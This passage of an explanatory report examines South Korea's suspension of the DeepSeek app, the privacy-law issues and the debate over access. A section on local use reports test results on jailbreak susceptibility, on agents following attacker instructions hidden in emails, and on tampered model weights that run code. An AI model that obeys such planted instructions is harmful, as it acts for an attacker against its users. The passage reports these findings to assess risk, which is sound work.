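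It is unclear how many of these flaws DeepSeek fixed, because Korea JoongAng Daily reported its security repairs without listing them. The repairs may have included the unencrypted connections and the weak encryption key. NowSecure hoped for such repairs, but warned that companies and agencies would still struggle to reduce the risk of having their data stored in China.

### The blocks after the app's return

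The app's return on 28 April did not lift any of the official blocks. The PIPC had asked whether DeepSeek complied with PIPA, while the police had blocked it "until its security is verified", and DeepSeek could comply with PIPA without meeting the police's condition. The NIS had promised to inspect DeepSeek's technical safety thoroughly with other agencies. A good result from that inspection would have been a more natural reason for the police to restore access than a new privacy policy.

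The trade ministry had called its block temporary, but the April corrections did not remove the reason for it. DeepSeek still stored users' data in China, so any ministry that had blocked the service over Article 7 had the same grounds at the end of the year as in February.

In January 2026, Christakis and Raj listed South Korea among the countries that had restricted DeepSeek on government devices. Their summary does not distinguish blocks still in force from any that had ended, so it does not show which ministries were still blocking DeepSeek then or which blocks remain in late 2026.

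## The case for access, and the points in dispute

Few South Koreans seem to have opposed the suspension. People who welcomed DeepSeek mostly argued that a cheap and capable model with open weights was good for Korean users and companies, and that the country should try to match it. They could believe this and still accept a suspension of a few weeks while the PIPC inspected the app.

### What South Koreans saw in DeepSeek

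Lee Je-hyun, who leads work on AI and computational science at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, wrote about the "democratisation of AI development" in *AI의 혜택을 누구에게나, 돛 올린 'AI 개발 민주화'* (2025). Lee says the example of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other young Chinese people gives many Koreans confidence that they could do the same. Lee credits Koreans who voiced this confidence with pushing the government to secure 18,000 advanced AI chips early and form a team to catch up. Korean experts had asked for such a team in early February, according to *Experts call on Korea to form 'DeepSeek-pursuing' task force*, as ministries were blocking the chatbot.

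The columnists Chyung and Cho, in *DeepSeek and privacy*, attribute DeepSeek's popularity to high performance at a much lower cost than its Western competitors. They also report that Naver responded by making its own model cheaper to run, so Koreans could benefit from DeepSeek without using it. But Kakao's leaders suspected that extra spending on safety might cancel out the savings.

Some of the early claims about cost were wrong. Lee quotes a Korean newspaper report that DeepSeek bought 2,048 Nvidia chips for about 8 billion won. That would be roughly 4 million won per chip, a small fraction of what such chips sell for. The 8 billion won total is close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek claimed for training a model, so the newspaper probably mistook the training cost for the price of the chips.

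The price customers pay is a better test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The comparison had shifted by April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the newer model cost less than a comparable American one on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. It was about eight months behind the leading American models in capability. NIST belongs to a department whose secretary had called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so a result in DeepSeek's favour is fairly credible.

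These prices matter mainly to companies that build software on DeepSeek's models, and the suspension did not stop them from doing so. People who only wanted to chat could still use the website. Employers were probably a bigger obstacle than the suspension. *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (Kwak, 2025) reports that Hyundai Motor, Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics and the four largest banking groups all barred DeepSeek at work. Five days before the PIPC announced the suspension, The Korea Herald's *Security worries over AI* (2025) described some of the reaction as "outright phobia".

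Universities took a milder approach. Following advice from the education ministry, Korea University told people in *딥시크(DeepSeek) 등 생성형 AI 서비스 이용 시 주의사항 안내* (2025) to keep personal data and unpublished work out of AI services, switch off training on their chats, and check the answers. A policy based on the case for access would look roughly like this.

Supporters of access can also point out that DeepSeek is not the only service that sends prompts abroad. Lee Kang-hye (2026) notes in *생성형 AI와 개인정보 국외이전* that foreign companies run many of the AI services popular in South Korea, and that even Korean services may run on foreign clouds. If sending prompts abroad were unacceptable in itself, South Koreans would lose ChatGPT too. Lee Kang-hye is a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, the firm DeepSeek appointed as its Korean agent, but the column is about AI services generally and does not defend DeepSeek.

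### Beijing's objection

On 17 February, the day the PIPC announced the suspension, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated the ministry's objection of 6 February, urging countries not to "overstretch the concept of security or politicize trade and technology issues". Kwak reports that the Chinese embassy in Seoul had nothing to add and that South Korea's foreign ministry said Beijing had made no official complaint.

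Guo's objection does not fit the suspension very well, because the PIPC had cited privacy law, and DeepSeek had admitted neglecting that law and agreed to withdraw the app. It applies better to the official blocks, since several ministries were worried about Chinese law regardless of what DeepSeek had done. But a government can have a real security concern about a foreign company, and Guo gave no evidence that South Korea's concern was a pretext.

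### Whether the regulator singled DeepSeek out

Chyung and Cho argue that Western AI companies face scrutiny but their services usually remain available, while governments often see Chinese AI companies as direct security risks. The PIPC's record only partly fits this pattern.

The closest comparison is a decision the PIPC made on 22 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek launched in South Korea. According to the PIPC (2025), the Korean payment service Kakao Pay had sent data on about 40 million users to Alipay, a payment company of Chinese origin, without proper consent. It did so every day from June 2019 to May 2024. Alipay used the data to score how likely each person was to have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store, but Kakao Pay also sent data on Android users, who did not need such a score.

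The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. It fined Apple about 2.4 billion won, mainly because Apple had not told users that its contractor, Alipay, was processing their data. Apple's breach was much like DeepSeek's failure to disclose Volcano Engine, but the PIPC did not fine DeepSeek.

Other cases support the same conclusion. The IAPP lists a fine of 1.97 billion won in July 2024 for AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site that passed Korean customers' details to foreign sellers without disclosing it. In November 2024, Meta received a much larger fine, 21.6 billion won, for inferring users' religious and political views for advertising without separate consent.

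The Kakao Pay, AliExpress and DeepSeek cases all involved Chinese companies, so the PIPC may look harder at overseas transfers when China is involved. But three cases are not much evidence. The PIPC opened the Kakao Pay investigation after media reports, and Kakao Pay, a Korean company, received the largest fine of the three.

The 2024 inspection of six AI services provides a better argument against the suspension. The PIPC used the same procedure for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as for DeepSeek, but apparently did not ask any of them to leave the app stores during the five-month inspection. The PIPC answered that DeepSeek had neither told users about the transfers nor asked for their consent. That failure justifies the corrections, but Apple had not told users about Alipay either, and the App Store stayed open. A better defence of the suspension is that DeepSeek was gaining users very quickly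 and was willing to pause.

The PIPC has continued to check DeepSeek and has found similar failings at other companies. On 9 September 2026 it recommended improvements to DeepSeek, OpenAI, the Korean AI company Wrtn, Tesla Korea and Nike, after following up on companies whose privacy policies it had rated poorly in 2025. Jeon (2026), in *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고*, reports that DeepSeek had answered Korean users' privacy questions in Chinese, Tesla Korea had answered in English, and Wrtn had not answered. OpenAI's and Nike's Korean agents gave callers an email address, but messages sent there got no reply.

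Politicians may pay more attention to Chinese companies than the regulator does. In October 2026 the PIPC was examining seven Korean and foreign makers of internet-connected cars. Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, disclosed an on-site investigation of one of them, the Chinese brand Zeekr, after a lawmaker raised the possibility of data going to China (Park, 2026, *개인정보위, 中 커넥티드카 조사…국외 이전·유출 우려 점검*).

Several ministries did single DeepSeek out by blocking it while leaving other chatbots available. India's finance ministry was more even-handed. Christakis and Raj report that in January 2025 it advised staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices.

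### Whether disclosure answers the security worry

Before April 2025, a Korean user's prompt went to DeepSeek's own servers in China, and DeepSeek also passed it to Volcano Engine. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, draws a distinction under European law that helps separate these two steps.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for transferring personal data to other countries. Under guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators, a transfer occurs only when an organisation bound by the GDPR sends data to another organisation outside the EU. When a woman in Berlin types a prompt into the app and it goes straight to China, DeepSeek collects it directly from her, not from such an organisation. Christakis therefore argues that the transfer rules don't apply. DeepSeek must still have a legal basis for using the prompt, tell her what it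 does with it, and keep it secure.

Passing Europeans' prompts to Volcano Engine, by contrast, would probably count as a transfer even though both companies are in China, because the GDPR binds DeepSeek when it serves Europeans.

PIPA seems to work similarly in practice. Lee Kang-hye explains that typing personal data into a prompt counts as collection under PIPA, while overseas transfers have their own rules. For a transfer, a company must tell users the purpose, the data involved, the destination country, how long the recipient will keep the data, and how to refuse. The PIPC's findings on transfers concerned the four companies that received data from DeepSeek, and it accepted DeepSeek's own storage in China. But the PIPC's handling of one case doesn't prove that PIPA exempts direct collection from its transfer rules.

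The distinction matters much less for security. Chinese intelligence law applies to both DeepSeek and Volcano Engine, so ending the onward transfer reduced the number of companies holding new prompts but left those prompts within the Chinese government's reach. Telling users about the storage doesn't change this.

Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), tried to use privacy law to address Chinese government access directly. She argued that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data was as well protected in China as in the EU. She said that Chinese authorities had extensive access to companies' data and that users had no enforceable rights there. On this view, DeepSeek could not make its transfers of data to China lawful just by disclosing them.

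Christakis thinks Berlin may have relied on the wrong part of the GDPR, because DeepSeek collects the data directly. But Kamp's office also referred to transfers to "Chinese data processors", so part of its case may concern companies like Volcano Engine.

Supporters of access have a better reply to the security case than disclosure. American agencies also have legal ways to get data from American companies, so a Korean official preparing for tariff talks with Washington has good reason to keep her notes out of ChatGPT. But this is mainly an argument for blocking more services, not for unblocking DeepSeek. And because South Korea is an American ally, most ministries would reasonably worry less about American access to their data than Chinese access.

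### Whether local use removes the risk

Users who run a local copy of DeepSeek's open weights don't send their prompts to the company, so the prompts can't leak from its databases and Chinese authorities can't demand them from the company. But running the full model is mainly an option for companies, universities and ministries.

The model itself can still cause problems. In NIST's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones, and since NIST ran the weights itself, this slant would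 remain in a local copy.

Newer versions of DeepSeek differ widely in how easily they can be jailbroken. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 but 45.3% of the time against a variant called V3.2-Speciale. These figures aren't directly comparable with NIST's because the tests differed. NIST reported only on capability and cost when it evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026, so its results don't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the security weaknesses.

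The risk also depends on how the model is used. A hospital that uses a local copy to summarise letters faces little risk from jailbreaks by its own staff. A company that lets the model read incoming emails and act on them is much more exposed, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email.

The security risk also depends on which copy users download. Christakis reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but did find modified versions that could run an attacker's code when loaded. Even the official setup calls for some caution, because it required users to allow code that came with the model to run.

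Governments disagree about whether running DeepSeek locally is acceptable. The University of Idaho, applying US Department of Energy requirements, banned even downloaded weights on the department's devices. India's technology minister said DeepSeek could be hosted on Indian servers after security checks, according to Christakis and Raj. For a ministry worried only about leaks to China, the Indian approach makes more sense, provided the ministry doesn't give the model much power to act on its own.

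### Whether negotiation worked better than a ban

South Korea obtained more concessions from DeepSeek than Italy or Germany did. On 28 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked the company for information. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force a year later.

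In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop transferring user data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The companies had to review the report but did not have to remove the app, and both declined to do so. The app was still available in Germany in January 2026. It is unclear whether its status in Germany or South Korea had changed by late 2026.

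Whether a regulator makes a request or imposes a ban explains little by itself about whether a company cooperates. Like South Korea, Berlin began by asking DeepSeek to withdraw voluntarily, but that failed. When Italy's Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI made changes and the ban ended within weeks.

Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea because of the PIPC's enforcement record, the rules on local representation, and the value of the Korean market.

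The enforcement record is a plausible explanation, because the PIPC had ordered Alipay to destroy a model only weeks before the suspension, and models are DeepSeek's main asset. But Italy's Garante also had a strong record, having fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, more than twice what the PIPC fined Kakao Pay and Apple together.

Local representation explains less about the suspension. South Korea strengthened its rules in April 2025 to require foreign companies with a Korean business unit to make that unit their representative, but DeepSeek had no office in the country and had withdrawn the app two months earlier.

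The market's value may have mattered, since the PIPC's chair said DeepSeek considered South Korea important. However, Germany has a much larger population, and there are no published figures on what either country was worth to DeepSeek.

Christakis and Raj also suggest that DeepSeek may simply have been overwhelmed. It reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and it soon faced regulators in more than a dozen countries. A company in that position might well concentrate on the regulator that offered a clear way to resume downloads.

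Perhaps the best explanation is that the PIPC asked for changes that were easy to make. DeepSeek could write a Korean privacy policy, add an opt-out and stop sending prompts to Volcano Engine without rebuilding its service. It made similarly easy changes in Europe, adding European terms to its privacy policy in February 2025 and appointing an EU representative in May, a week after Greece's regulator ordered it to. Christakis notes that its policy now also gives EU users a right to opt out of training. But DeepSeek has not offered to store Europeans' data outside China, and satisfying Berlin might well have required that.

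These explanations all rest on one company's dealings with a handful of regulators, and several could be true at once. If the PIPC had also asked DeepSeek to store Korean data outside China, DeepSeek's response would have shown much more clearly whether it was especially willing to cooperate with South Korea or had just faced easier demands there.
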